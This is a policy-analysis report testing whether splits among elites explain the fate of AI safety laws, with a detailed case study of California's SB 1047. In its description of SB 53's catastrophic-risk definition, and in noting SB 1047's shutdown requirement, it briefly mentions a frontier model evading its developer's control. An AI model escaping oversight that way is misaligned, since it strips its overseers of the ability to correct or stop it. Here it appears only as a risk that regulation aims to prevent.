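# Divisions among elites as an explanation of whether AI safety laws pass or fail

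## The AI safety measures in dispute and how each could become law

Since about 2023, governments in the United States and the European Union have been trying to write rules for the most capable AI systems. The worry is that such a system could carry out a large cyberattack, escape its developer's control or help someone build a biological weapon. Some attempts became law, some did not, and one lasted only until the next US president took office.

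One explanation for this mixed record is that AI safety measures pass or fail mainly because of divisions among the people who hold power in government, industry and the security services. On this account, public opinion, the technology and the quality of the bills matter much less.

A California bill shows why it seems plausible that divisions among elites affect whether AI safety laws pass. In August 2024 both houses of the state legislature passed SB 1047, which would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest AI models. Seventy-eight legislators voted yes in the final votes, most of them from Governor Gavin Newsom's own party, but Newsom vetoed the bill a month later. This is only suggestive, because a governor who simply thinks a bill is badly designed will also veto it, and Newsom (2024) gave such reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*.

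### What the rules ask of developers

An AI safety measure, in the sense used here, is a law, order or binding rule that aims to reduce severe harm from advanced AI systems. Most such measures cover frontier models, the most capable general AI models of their time. These belong to the wider class of foundation models: large models that people can adapt to many tasks. (The final EU law says "general-purpose AI model" instead.)

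California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is a useful example of the usual provisions because New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, starts by defining catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

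A large developer's central duty is to publish and follow a safety plan, which the law calls a frontier AI framework. The plan must describe how the developer decides that a model has become dangerous, what it does then, how it protects the model's weights (the learned numbers that make the model work) from theft, and how it handles risks from using the model inside the company. The safety standard is mostly set by the company rather than the state, but the state can penalize the company for breaking it.

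SB 53 addresses testing through the developer's plan and prescribes no particular test. When a large developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

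SB 53 does not go as far as requiring audits. *All Eyes on Sacramento* (Kohler, 2024), written before SB 1047 was vetoed, explains that the bill would have required one every year. Illinois was the first state to enact such a requirement. Under its act, an independent third party checks each year whether the developer complies with the law (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*).

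Liability can mean a fine for failing to do what the statute requires, such as publishing the plan, or responsibility for the harm itself. SB 53 caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. For the smallest company that counts as "large" under the law, $1 million is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. Illinois allows fines of up to $3 million for later violations, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. SB 1047 went further toward making developers responsible for harm. By Kohler's account, it would have required them to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harms, and let the attorney general seek damages and court orders. Developers would also have had to keep the ability to fully shut down any model under their control. The California Assembly Committee on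 Privacy and Consumer Protection described SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor".

### Why laws count computing power or revenue

A law about frontier models has to specify which models it covers, preferably before developers build them. Nobody can measure how dangerous a model is before training it, but developers know roughly how much computing they will use, so the usual threshold is a number of arithmetic operations. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations.

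Revenue thresholds serve a different purpose, which is to separate companies that can afford a compliance department from those that can't. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on frontier developers that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives the same figure for Illinois. SB 1047 had instead combined a computing threshold with a training cost of more than $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning an existing model.

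In his veto message, Newsom criticized this whole approach, writing that smaller, specialized models might turn out to be as dangerous as the big ones, so a law based on size could give the public "a false sense of security". The objection has some force, because computing power is a proxy for capability and becomes a less accurate one as better training methods produce the same ability with fewer operations. SB 53 kept a computing threshold, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, and to consider whether a developer can tell in advance that the law covers it and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact.

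The alternative is to test what a model can do. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 does this for hacking ability. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified benchmarking process to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Freshfields' *Trump Executive Order on AI* (2026) points out that this will leave developers with little idea where the threshold is. That is a smaller problem in a voluntary scheme than it would be in a law with fines.

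### The routes to law

In California, a bill needs a majority in both the Assembly and the Senate. If the second chamber amends it, the first has to vote again, which is why SB 1047 has two Senate tallies. The Senate first passed it 32–1, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024). *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, lists the final votes as 48–16 in the Assembly and 30–9 in the Senate. Once both chambers pass a bill, the governor can sign it, veto it or let it become law unsigned.

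Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, which is 54 of 80 members in the Assembly and 27 of 40 in the Senate, the threshold listed beside vetoed bills in the California State Senate's *Governor's Vetoes* (2024). SB 1047 had passed the Senate with enough votes for an override. It was six votes short in the Assembly, but 16 members there had not voted, so an override was possible. The legislature never held an override vote. It has not overridden any governor in more than four decades, so a veto in California is final in practice.

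New York and Illinois work in much the same way, with two chambers and a governor, although Illinois needs only three-fifths to override.

**Washington.** A federal bill must pass the House of Representatives and the Senate, then get the president's signature or, after a veto, a two-thirds vote in each chamber. The Senate is usually the hard part. It can pass a bill quickly, without a roll call, when a senator asks for unanimous consent and nobody objects. The party cloakrooms, which are staff offices just off the floor, check for objections with every senator's office beforehand, and one objection is enough to block this route. Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*, reported such a case from September 29, 2026, when Mark Warner, a Democrat, tried to pass an AI risk management bill and, by his office's account, the Republican Ted Cruz objected.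 Earlier that month, a Republican's request for an "AI Emergency Button Act" also failed, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

A bill can still pass after a senator objects, but the process is slower because the majority leader has to find floor time and 60 of the 100 senators generally have to agree to end debate. Certain budget bills need only a simple majority, which makes it attractive to add other measures to them. The 2025 proposal to stop states from regulating AI for ten years was included in one of these bills.

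That proposal was an attempt at preemption, in which a federal rule overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Congress can preempt any of the state laws discussed here, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where federal law preempts it. Preemption would also have effects beyond California, New York and Illinois. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that these three states have together created a national standard in practice, since frontier developers operate there and everywhere else.

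**Brussels.** The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes a regulation. The elected European Parliament and the Council, where ministers of the member governments sit, each adopt a position, and negotiators from all three bodies then bargain over a common text. Parliament and the Council must both approve the result, the Council by a weighted majority of governments. No official has a final veto like Newsom's. Once adopted, a regulation applies directly in every member state, and softening it later requires going through the same procedure again.

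**An executive order** doesn't need the legislature's approval. It binds federal agencies, but it can bind private companies only as far as an existing statute allows. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents powers over industry for national defense, to require developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about their training runs, their security and the results of red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). The weakness of an executive order is that the next president can revoke it by signing another, as Trump did on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

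Trump's June 2026 order puts no such duty on developers. Freshfields' summary describes a framework that lets companies give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to trusted partners, and a clause that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance.

The White House accord of September 29, 2026 has even less legal force, because it is a two-page agreement between the president and six companies: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though its text acknowledges that it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law. Trump called the accord morally binding.

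### The measures and their status

Two of the nine entries below are not strictly AI safety measures. The moratorium would have blocked such measures, and the accord is not binding. The list includes both because the same people fought over or signed them.

| Measure | Date | Main duty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (Biden) | Signed October 30, 2023 | Report training, security and red-team results to the government | Revoked January 20, 2025 |
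| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose AI models | In force August 1, 2024 | Document models; for the most powerful, assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | In force; model duties began August 2, 2025 |
| SB 1047 (California) | Final vote August 29, 2024 | Safety plan, shutdown ability, yearly audit, reasonable care | Vetoed September 29, 2024 |
| Moratorium on state AI laws (Congress) | In the 2025 budget bill | Bar states from regulating AI for ten years | Removed by the Senate July 1, 2025 |
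| SB 53 (California) | Signed September 29, 2025 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | In force since January 1, 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed December 2025 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Executive order on AI innovation and security (Trump) | Signed June 2, 2026 | Federal cyber defense; voluntary early access to models | In force; voluntary for developers |
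| SB 315 (Illinois) | Signed July 6, 2026 | Safety plan, incident reports, yearly outside audit | Takes effect January 1, 2027; plan and audit duties a year later |
| White House accord | Signed September 29, 2026 | Internal controls, internal checks, outside auditor, board oversight | Voluntary; first deadline December 31, 2026 |

Some of the vote counts are less certain than the dates. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records the Senate's final vote on SB 53 as 29–8. The California Legislature's *SB 53* gives the Assembly vote as 45–7 but notes that the roll call was not yet available, while FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* lists 59 members in favor. The bill passed comfortably on either count. For Illinois, the compliance site Tech Jacks Solutions reports votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House.

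The accord had no deadlines until December, when the six companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors do not yet have a deadline for finishing their work, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

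## What counts as an elite, a division and a decisive cause

Almost every bill, including SB 1047, has powerful people on both sides, so a split is easy to find after the fact. To test the explanation, we need definitions strict enough that some measures could fail to fit it.

### Who belongs to the elite

In this report, an elite is a person whose position lets them directly shape or block a measure. Officeholders, senior officials, company leaders, major donors and recognized experts can qualify.

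Defining elites by position follows the American sociologist C. Wright Mills. In *The Power Elite* (1956), he argued that the people at the top of the big corporations, the executive branch and the military made the decisions that mattered nationally, while professional politicians in Congress had sunk to "the middle levels of power". Mills also pointed out that a failure to act can have larger consequences than a decision, so people in top posts count even when they do nothing. For example, a majority leader can stop an AI bill by never scheduling a vote on it.

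Mills described these people as "frequently in some tension" and wrote that factions existed among them. But he thought that their shared interests, similar careers and regular moves between business, government and the military outweighed their quarrels.

In *A Critique of the Ruling Elite Model* (1958), the political scientist Robert Dahl objected that nobody could disprove the claim that a ruling elite exists. If a city's visible leaders turn out not to be a ruling elite, a believer can always say that hidden leaders stand behind them, and others behind those. Dahl preferred to study decisions. In New Haven, Connecticut, he looked at urban redevelopment, public education and party nominations, and treated the people who got their proposals adopted as the most influential. Baldwin's *The Faces of Power Revisited* recounts that these were different people in each area.

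If Mills was right, AI laws would pass in whatever form suits the leading companies, the White House and the security services, with legislators arguing over details, and most splits would be too shallow to change a big outcome. If Dahl was right, different people would win on chip exports, chatbots for children and frontier models, depending on who cared most and organized best, and splits would be so common that they accompany the bills that fail as well as those that pass. The claim that splits are decisive fits neither view well. It fits best in a world where powerful people usually agree enough to stop a measure, and an occasional split among them allows one to pass.

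G. William Domhoff, a sociologist who defends a corrected version of Mills, thinks the United States has been such a world. In *C. Wright Mills, Power Structure Research, and the Failures of Mainstream Political Science*, Domhoff (2007) argues that rare disagreements between northern and southern capitalists made two laws possible. Southern Democrats accepted the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 because it excluded farm, seasonal and domestic workers, who made up most of the southern labor force. In 1964 enough northern Republicans, encouraged by many corporate leaders, agreed to end the southern filibuster against the Civil Rights Act. Even in Domhoff's account, these splits were only part of the cause, because strikers and the civil rights movement put the issues on the agenda. He also chose two laws that passed, so we can learn little from them about how often similar splits failed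 to produce a law.

Dahl's method also misses some uses of power. In 1962 Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz pointed out that people can exercise power by keeping a proposal from being considered at all. If united company leaders persuaded a legislator not to introduce an AI bill, that bill would not appear in any list of failures. A comparison of known measures therefore probably underestimates what a united elite can do.

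The definition is easy to apply to a governor but harder to apply to people outside government. A winner of the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, counts if legislators or officials consult them on the measure, for instance as an adviser to its sponsor, but the prize alone isn't enough. A union leader counts if the union is a major donor to the politicians who will decide. Mills would probably have left union leaders out. Dahl would have waited to see whether they won anything, but that test can't be used here because membership of the elite would then depend on the outcome. A large donor counts if the money goes to the deciding politicians or to a group campaigning on the measure, but not if it all goes to unrelated causes such as museums. An AI company's chief executive who signs an open letter counts, but an employee who signs it does not, however well informed, because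 the employee can neither commit the company nor stop the bill.

### Four kinds of division

A division is an open or documented disagreement over a specific measure among elites in the same camp, which can be an industry, a party, a government or a system of agencies. This excludes ordinary lobbying, such as a consumer group supporting a bill that a technology trade association opposes. It also excludes Ted Cruz blocking Mark Warner's AI bill in September 2026, because Cruz is a Republican and Warner is a Democrat. Two AI companies are divided if they take opposite sides on a bill, and so are a governor and a legislature of the same party. The camp has to be fixed in advance, because everyone mentioned so far belongs to "the American elite", and a camp that wide would turn every dispute into a division.

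People in one camp often divide over material interests. A rule against publishing model weights costs little to a company that only sells access to its models, but it could ruin one that gives its models away. Research on business conflict in politics starts from such differences. Other divisions are about belief. Two executives with similar sums at stake may disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Officials also fight over jurisdiction, as when two agencies both want to be the one that tests models. Scholars of bureaucratic politics, most famously Graham Allison, made this kind of bargaining among officials central to their account of government. People who want the same end can also disagree about tactics. One supporter of a bill will take a weaker version this year, while another would rather wait for a strong one.

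A practical way to tell these divisions apart is to ask what would end them. An exemption would satisfy a company worried about costs but not an executive who thinks the danger is imaginary. Putting a different agency in charge would settle only a fight over jurisdiction.

People's accounts of their own motives are unreliable. Mills's example was Charles Wilson, the General Motors executive who became secretary of defense. Mills thought Wilson sincerely believed that the country's good and General Motors' good were the same. An AI executive can be just as sincere in supporting a safety rule that burdens a competitor. A record of a division should therefore include what each company stood to gain or lose, as well as what its leaders said.

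### Origins in research on protest and regime change

The idea that divisions among elites create openings for others comes from the study of protest movements and dictatorships. Its best-known form is political opportunity theory. In *Power in Movement*, Tarrow (2016) defines political opportunities as features of the political environment that encourage people to act together by changing their expectations of success. The four he considers especially important are new access to participation, shifting political alignments, influential allies and splits within the elite. According to Kriesi, Tarrow added conflict among elites to his list in 1989. Doug McAdam's similar list instead includes the stability or instability of elite alignments.

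In Tarrow's account, a split encourages people with few resources to risk protesting, and it gives members of the elite who are out of power a reason to take up the protesters' cause. He cites Spain and Brazil in the 1970s and 1980s, where opposition movements exploited the gap between what Guillermo O'Donnell and Philippe Schmitter called hard-liners and soft-liners. Hard-liners, according to a passage quoted in Biekart's *Guillermo O'Donnell's 'Thoughtful Wishing' about Democracy and Regime Change* (2015), believe that authoritarian rule can and should continue. Soft-liners may at first be just as ready to use repression, and break away only later. *Some Problems in the Study of the Transition to Democracy*, a Wilson Center working paper, places the first critical threshold at the point when a group inside the ruling bloc seeks support from outside it. The nearest equivalent in AI politics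 would be a company that breaks with its trade association's position and starts working with a bill's sponsor, although the company would risk much less than a dissident general does.

*Caught in a Winding, Snarling Vine* (Goodwin and Jasper, 1999) argues that this theory is true by definition if "opportunity" means anything that helps people act together. If it means a short list like McAdam's, the theory can't explain the movements that researchers actually study, and researchers keep adding items to make it fit. The paper quotes a warning from Tarrow himself against specifying the opportunity after the event. I think this criticism applies fully to elite divisions over AI.

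*Fifty Cases of Political Contention* covers rebellions, reform campaigns and cultural movements, and judges elite divisions clearly important in 24 of the fifty. So movements can arise without a split. Elite divisions were important less often in the cases most relevant to AI law, 7 of the 22 coded as simply democratic, against 17 of the other 28. Leaving out the four of those 22 that were purely cultural, such as hip-hop and Alcoholics Anonymous, raises the share only to 7 of 18. Because a movement emerged in all fifty cases, they don't show how often elites split and no movement followed.

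All of this research is mainly about why people start to protest or why regimes fall, rather than why statutes pass. A campaign for AI safety that has company leaders and large donors on its side is also hardly a movement of outsiders. The theory offers a plausible mechanism, but Domhoff's two laws are more relevant as evidence about legislation.

### Which way a split should push

One can answer Goodwin and Jasper's complaint simply by stating beforehand what effect each kind of split should have. A split among a measure's opponents should help it, because divided opponents lobby less effectively and wavering officials can point to the defectors. A split among its supporters should hurt it, as should a split among the people whose consent it needs, since one refusal may stop it. Veto-player theory develops this last point.

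Without this rule, one could explain any outcome by a split, crediting a bill's passage to a divided industry or blaming its failure on a divided government. Often both are divided, and then the rule gives no prediction, so the case should not count as a success for the claim whichever way the vote went. The rule also applies when elites are united. If measures regularly pass over the objections of a united industry, or fail although everyone whose consent they need is in favor, then something other than elite division is determining the outcomes.

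In an invented example, Senator Okafor introduces a state bill requiring outside tests of frontier models. It can become law only if Speaker Lind schedules a vote in the other chamber and Governor Reyes signs it. All three belong to the same party. Two AI companies, Northgate and Tallis, oppose the bill through their trade association. On February 1 Okafor amends it to accept tests that companies already pay for. Northgate pays for such tests, but Tallis doesn't. On March 10 Northgate announces that it now supports the bill. Lind's chamber passes it in May, and Reyes signs it in June.

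This is a division of material interest among opponents, so it should have helped the bill, which did become law. If both companies had instead stayed opposed, while Lind and Reyes each wanted a different agency to run the tests, that division should have hurt the bill. If the bill had passed anyway, the case would count against the claim, even if someone said afterwards that the friction had produced a healthy compromise.

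### What makes a split decisive

Northgate's switch was in the expected direction, but that doesn't show that it mattered. A split would be *necessary* if no AI safety law ever passed without one, and *sufficient* if every bill with divided opponents passed. Both claims seem far too strong to be true, since a single law passed despite united industry opposition would refute the first, and a single failed bill with divided opponents would refute the second.

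A cause is decisive in a particular case if the outcome would have differed without it, other things being equal. Suppose Governor Reyes had promised in January to sign any testing bill that reached the governor's desk. Northgate's switch might have been enough to win Reyes over, but Reyes would have signed without it, so it would not have been decisive for the signature. Likewise, if SB 1047's design alone was enough to make Newsom veto it, divisions among elites were not decisive for the veto.

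Nobody can observe the same year without the split, so the evidence has to come from the details of what happened. Political scientists call the study of such details process tracing. Stephen Van Evera and Andrew Bennett developed a set of tests for it, which *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) explains using a Sherlock Holmes story.

Failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing doesn't prove it. In the story, someone drugs a stable boy with opium hidden in a curry. Only a member of the trainer's household could have put the curry in the boy's food, so the suspect from outside is cleared. Passing a smoking-gun test strongly supports a hypothesis, while failing weakens it only somewhat. The curry is a smoking gun for the hypothesis that the plot began inside the household. Collier's table also includes straw-in-the-wind tests, which shift the balance only slightly,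 and doubly decisive tests, which confirm one explanation and eliminate the rest. Doubly decisive tests are rare in social science, but several weaker tests together can have the same effect.

Timing is an obvious hoop test for Northgate's switch. Lind's office calendar, dated March 2, already lists the May vote. Northgate announced its support eight days later, so its switch didn't cause Lind to schedule the vote. The dates would prove little if Northgate had privately told Lind in February. The political scientist James Mahoney notes that this sort of doubt turns a hoop test into a mere straw in the wind. Governor Reyes signed in June, after the announcement, so the hypothesis that the switch caused the governor's decision passes the test.

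A smoking gun would be a February email in which Reyes's chief of staff advises a veto unless one of the big developers switches to supporting the bill. Not finding one would matter much less, because few offices put such advice in writing.

The reason for this asymmetry is Bayes' rule, on which, as Bennett (2014), in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research*, explains, the tests informally draw. The odds on a hypothesis after seeing some evidence are the odds before, multiplied by

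P(evidence if the hypothesis is true) / P(evidence if it is false).

Suppose an email like this would turn up in 30% of cases where a company's switch changed the governor's mind, and in 1% of cases where it didn't. Finding one would multiply the odds that the switch mattered by 30, and not finding one would multiply them by 0.70/0.99, or about 0.7. Suppose also that the governor would have known of the switch before signing in 99% of the cases where it mattered and in 60% of the others. Passing the timing test would then multiply the odds by only 1.65, while failing it would divide them by 40. These numbers are made up, and real ones would be guesses, but writing them down at least shows how much the conclusion depends on a document.

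Northgate would not have switched sides without Okafor's amendment, and if the email is genuine, the bill would not have been signed without that switch, so the amendment and the switch were both decisive. In a 2019 addendum, Collier cites work by Sherry Zaks showing that rival explanations are not always mutually exclusive. Similarly, in Domhoff's account of the 1935 labor act, excluding farm workers won the support of southern Democrats, so the bill's design worked through a division among elites.

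### The claim as a set of premises

One decisive split is not enough to show that AI safety measures pass or fail *mainly* because of elite divisions.

1. A small number of identifiable people were in a position to stop the measure or let it through.
2. Before the decision, some of those people, or others with direct access to them, disagreed over the measure with members of their own camp.
3. The disagreement changed what at least one decision-maker did, in the direction the rule predicts.
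4. Without the disagreement, other things being equal, the measure would have met the opposite fate.
5. The disagreement was not simply the route by which public opinion, the technology or the quality of the bill had its effect.
6. All of this holds for most AI safety measures, and no rival factor was decisive as often.

The first premise is fairly safe, given how laws are made in California, Washington and Brussels. The fourth is hard to establish, but emails, drafts and vote counts can provide some evidence. I think the fifth is the weakest, because elites often divide over the very things that the claim plays down. A legislator may break with other elites because voters are worried, an executive because a new model has frightened them, and a governor because the bill is badly drafted. The split can then be decisive in the strict sense and still be the result of one of these other causes.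 Documents that show what an official decided are also much easier to find than documents that show where the official's opinion came from.

### Recording a division before the outcome is known

The remaining danger is hindsight. Analysts judged which factors had been important in the fifty cases when they already knew that a movement had emerged, and anyone writing about a famous veto also knows the outcome. A coding rule can limit the resulting bias.

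The coder first records the date of the final decision, the camps, and each person's opening position on the measure. After that, the coder uses only documents written at least thirty days before the decision, including private ones released later. A division exists if one member of a camp wanted the measure to pass as it stood while another wanted it to fail or to change substantially. General remarks about regulation are not enough. Before considering the outcome, the coder records the kind of division, whether it is among opponents, supporters or people whose consent the measure needs, and the effect it should have.

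The thirty-day cutoff is arbitrary, but it is meant to exclude companies that endorse a bill only once it is certain to pass. The rule will also miss quarrels that nobody wrote down and real splits that open in the last month, which is an acceptable drawback.

The final decision on a bill can never count as evidence of the division. For SB 1047, the cutoff for evidence is August 30, 2024, the day after the last vote in the legislature. Newsom's veto a month later is the outcome to be explained, so the bill fits the claim only if the record up to the cutoff shows that people in the same camp disagreed about it.

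## How a divided industry affected California's SB 1047

### Research on united and divided business

In *American Business and Political Power*, the political scientist Mark Smith (2000) studied American lawmaking after the Second World War and found that when business as a whole was united on an issue, it tended to lose unless the public was on its side. Smith identified these issues from the positions of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which has members in almost every industry. Wilson (2001), reviewing the book, adds the other half of the finding, that business is more likely to win when it is less cohesive.

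The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates, air pollution and product liability, also attract the most media coverage, and unions and public interest groups organize around them. Unity is therefore a sign that business is in a hard fight, and probably isn't the reason it loses. The companies that oppose a particular bill may still be better off united, which is consistent with the rule that a split among a measure's opponents should help it. But simply comparing bills that faced a united industry with bills that faced a divided one would be misleading, because voters follow the bills that unite industry more closely.

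Wilson thinks that Smith draws stronger conclusions from some statistics than they support. His examples are the tests of whether recessions make politicians friendlier to business and whether think tanks shift public opinion, so this criticism applies less to Smith's main finding.

Hart's *Business Is Not an Interest Group* (2003) quotes Smith's remark that issues uniting most American companies "occur only rarely", and adds that companies have more power over narrow, obscure questions. Hart also argues that companies change their positions more easily than citizen groups, because company strategies change while citizen groups depend on members with fixed commitments. Some companies take up an issue mainly to be seen as good citizens. This flexibility and this concern for reputation are both relevant to Anthropic's behavior in 2024.

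Pagliari and Young (2015), in *Capital United*, studied when companies defend an industry other than their own. They collected 19,597 letters that companies and other groups sent to regulators in 630 public consultations between 1998 and 2013. The consultations covered proposed rules for finance, energy, agriculture, telecommunications and pharmaceuticals, mostly in English-speaking countries and the EU. In a sample of 193 consultations, they coded whether each letter writer wanted stricter rules, weaker rules or the rules as proposed. An industry scored high on unity if many companies from other industries wrote in and agreed with it.

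Finance had the highest score, with a coefficient of 0.57 (standard error 0.22) in the main regression after controlling for media attention, the type of regulator and other factors. Energy came second, but the difference was not statistically significant. Drug companies mostly faced new rules alone. Media attention had no clear effect on unity in most of the models, which is hard to reconcile with Smith, although a technical consultation is very different from a fight in Congress. Pagliari and Young measured who received support and did not test whether the supported industries won.

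AI was not one of their five industries. The closest thing to outside support in the SB 1047 fight came from venture capital firms, which belong to finance. But these firms owned stakes in AI companies, so they were largely protecting their own investments.

### The bill and its sponsors

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The bill had three sponsors, which in California means outside groups that help write and promote a bill. According to Astral Codex Ten, a blog whose account of the fight comes from anonymous supporters of the bill, they were the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit; Encode Justice, a youth group; and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. The last of these contributed a plan for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for academics and others who can't afford to train large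 models, so the bill combined two sets of goals from the start.

Under SB 1047, developers of models that took more than 10^26 operations and $100 million to train would have needed a safety plan, the ability to shut the models down and a yearly audit. They would also have had to test whether the models could cause critical harms, such as many deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Companies that rent out computing power would have had duties too, and a new Board of Frontier Models would have overseen the field.

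Kohler and Klaus (2024) point out in *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, though it sounds like the heaviest of these duties. In their view, the bill mostly spelled out what that care involves. It would also have let the state act against a company that refused to test its models, rather than leaving the courts to settle the matter after an accident.

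### The August amendments and the votes

The state Senate first passed the bill in May, by 32 votes to 1. Over the summer the opposition grew, and in mid-August Wiener accepted a large set of amendments in the Assembly's Appropriations Committee:

- Criminal penalties for perjury, which had applied to false statements about safety, were replaced with civil ones.
- Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe.
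- A planned new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, disappeared, leaving only the board.
- The attorney general could seek penalties only after actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
- Anyone who spent less than $10 million on fine-tuning another developer's model would not become responsible for it.

Anthropic had asked for several of these changes in July. In an August 21 letter to Newsom, quoted in Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California*, the company wrote that the bill was much better and that its "benefits likely outweigh its costs". This support was lukewarm, and Anthropic did not formally ask Newsom to sign the bill. OpenAI wrote to Wiener the same day to oppose the amended bill. Five days later, Musk posted that California should probably pass it.

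The Assembly approved the bill on August 28, and the Senate accepted the amended version the next day. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, one day before his deadline to act.

### Why companies and researchers disagreed

More than 150 organizations and individuals opposed the bill, more than three times as many as supported it, according to a Senate analysis cited by Pluribus News. Opponents included Google, Meta, OpenAI, business associations, venture capital firms and London Breed, then the mayor of San Francisco. But the number of opponents is a poor measure of their influence. A supporter of the bill at the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, argued that the opposition looked broader than it was because investors had mobilized companies they funded.

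Meta had the clearest material reason to object, because it let anyone download and modify its Llama models and couldn't supervise what people did with them. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, argued in Roll Call's *Members of Congress pushed back on California's AI bill* that a developer could test a model properly and still be held liable when someone else changed it and caused harm. He compared this to punishing the producer of a raw material. Supporters replied that the August amendments had largely dealt with the problem by limiting responsibility for other people's fine-tuning. The limit helped, but a company releasing a powerful model would still have had to consider what others might do with it.

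This doesn't explain why Google and OpenAI opposed the bill, since their leading models were available only through their own services. Both said the bill would hold back innovation, and OpenAI wanted Congress to set the rules instead. Like Meta, they had already promised the White House that they would test their models for dangerous abilities, so they probably objected to the penalties and the state's power to enforce that promise rather than to testing itself.

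The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz campaigned hardest in public. One of its partners, Anjney Midha, warned in June that other states would copy California. Y Combinator, which funds and trains start-ups, said that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how people would misuse their software. Wiener called this "categorically false". The fear of prison had some basis in the original bill, which contained perjury penalties, but perjury means knowingly lying under oath, not failing to predict misuse.

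Anthropic and OpenAI sold access to their models in much the same way, and both would have had to comply, so costs alone can't easily explain why they ended up on different sides. Anthropic said its work with biosecurity and cybersecurity experts pointed to serious misuse within perhaps one to three years. It may also have wanted a reputation as a responsible company, as Hart's account of corporate motives would suggest. Musk's xAI would also have had to comply. Musk had called for AI regulation for years, and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, advised xAI.

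Believing that AI could be catastrophic did not determine whether someone supported SB 1047. Roll Call reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Anthropic's, Dario Amodei, had both signed the Center for AI Safety's earlier warning about existential risk. Interests and tactics divided the AI companies at least as much as beliefs about the danger did.

Of the three researchers who won the 2018 Turing Award, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported the bill, while Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, had more direct influence than any of them. She wrote in *Fortune* that the shutdown requirement would devastate open-source AI. This misstated the bill, because the requirement applied only to models that a developer still controlled. But members of Congress cited her article, and Newsom later made her an adviser.

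Each side accused the other's experts of having conflicts of interest. Li had founded a start-up that Andreessen Horowitz backed. Hendrycks owned equity in an AI company and gave it up after critics used it against the bill. Astral Codex Ten values that equity at about $20 million.

Hollywood joined the supporters late. More than 125 actors, producers and musicians signed a letter asking Newsom to approve the bill, and the actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, sent its own. The union's letter seems to have been mostly about AI copying performers' voices and taking their jobs. Dean Ball, a policy writer who opposed SB 1047, complained that some of the actors didn't believe in catastrophic risk. Hollywood's support was still useful, but an appeal to the governor could not have helped the bill through the legislature.

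### The split among Democrats

Wiener's most damaging opponents may have been members of his own party. On August 15, Representative Zoe Lofgren and seven other House Democrats from California asked Newsom to veto the bill if it passed: Anna Eshoo, Ro Khanna, Scott Peters, Tony Cárdenas, Ami Bera, Nanette Barragán and Lou Correa. They wrote that methods for understanding and reducing AI risks were "still in their infancy" and that the bill focused on hypothetical disasters while neglecting deepfakes and misinformation. They also thought it would endanger open-source software and California's economy for "very little public safety benefit". Nancy Pelosi, the former House speaker, publicly opposed the bill the next day, calling it "ill informed".

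Some of this criticism was fair. The U.S. AI Safety Institute was still developing federal guidance on testing, as Newsom later noted in the veto message. Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, an opinion piece in favor of the bill, replies that guidance already existed and that SB 1047 didn't require anyone to follow it. Guidance can exist in draft and still be unfinished. The complaint about deepfakes was weaker, because the legislature was passing other bills on them in the same session.

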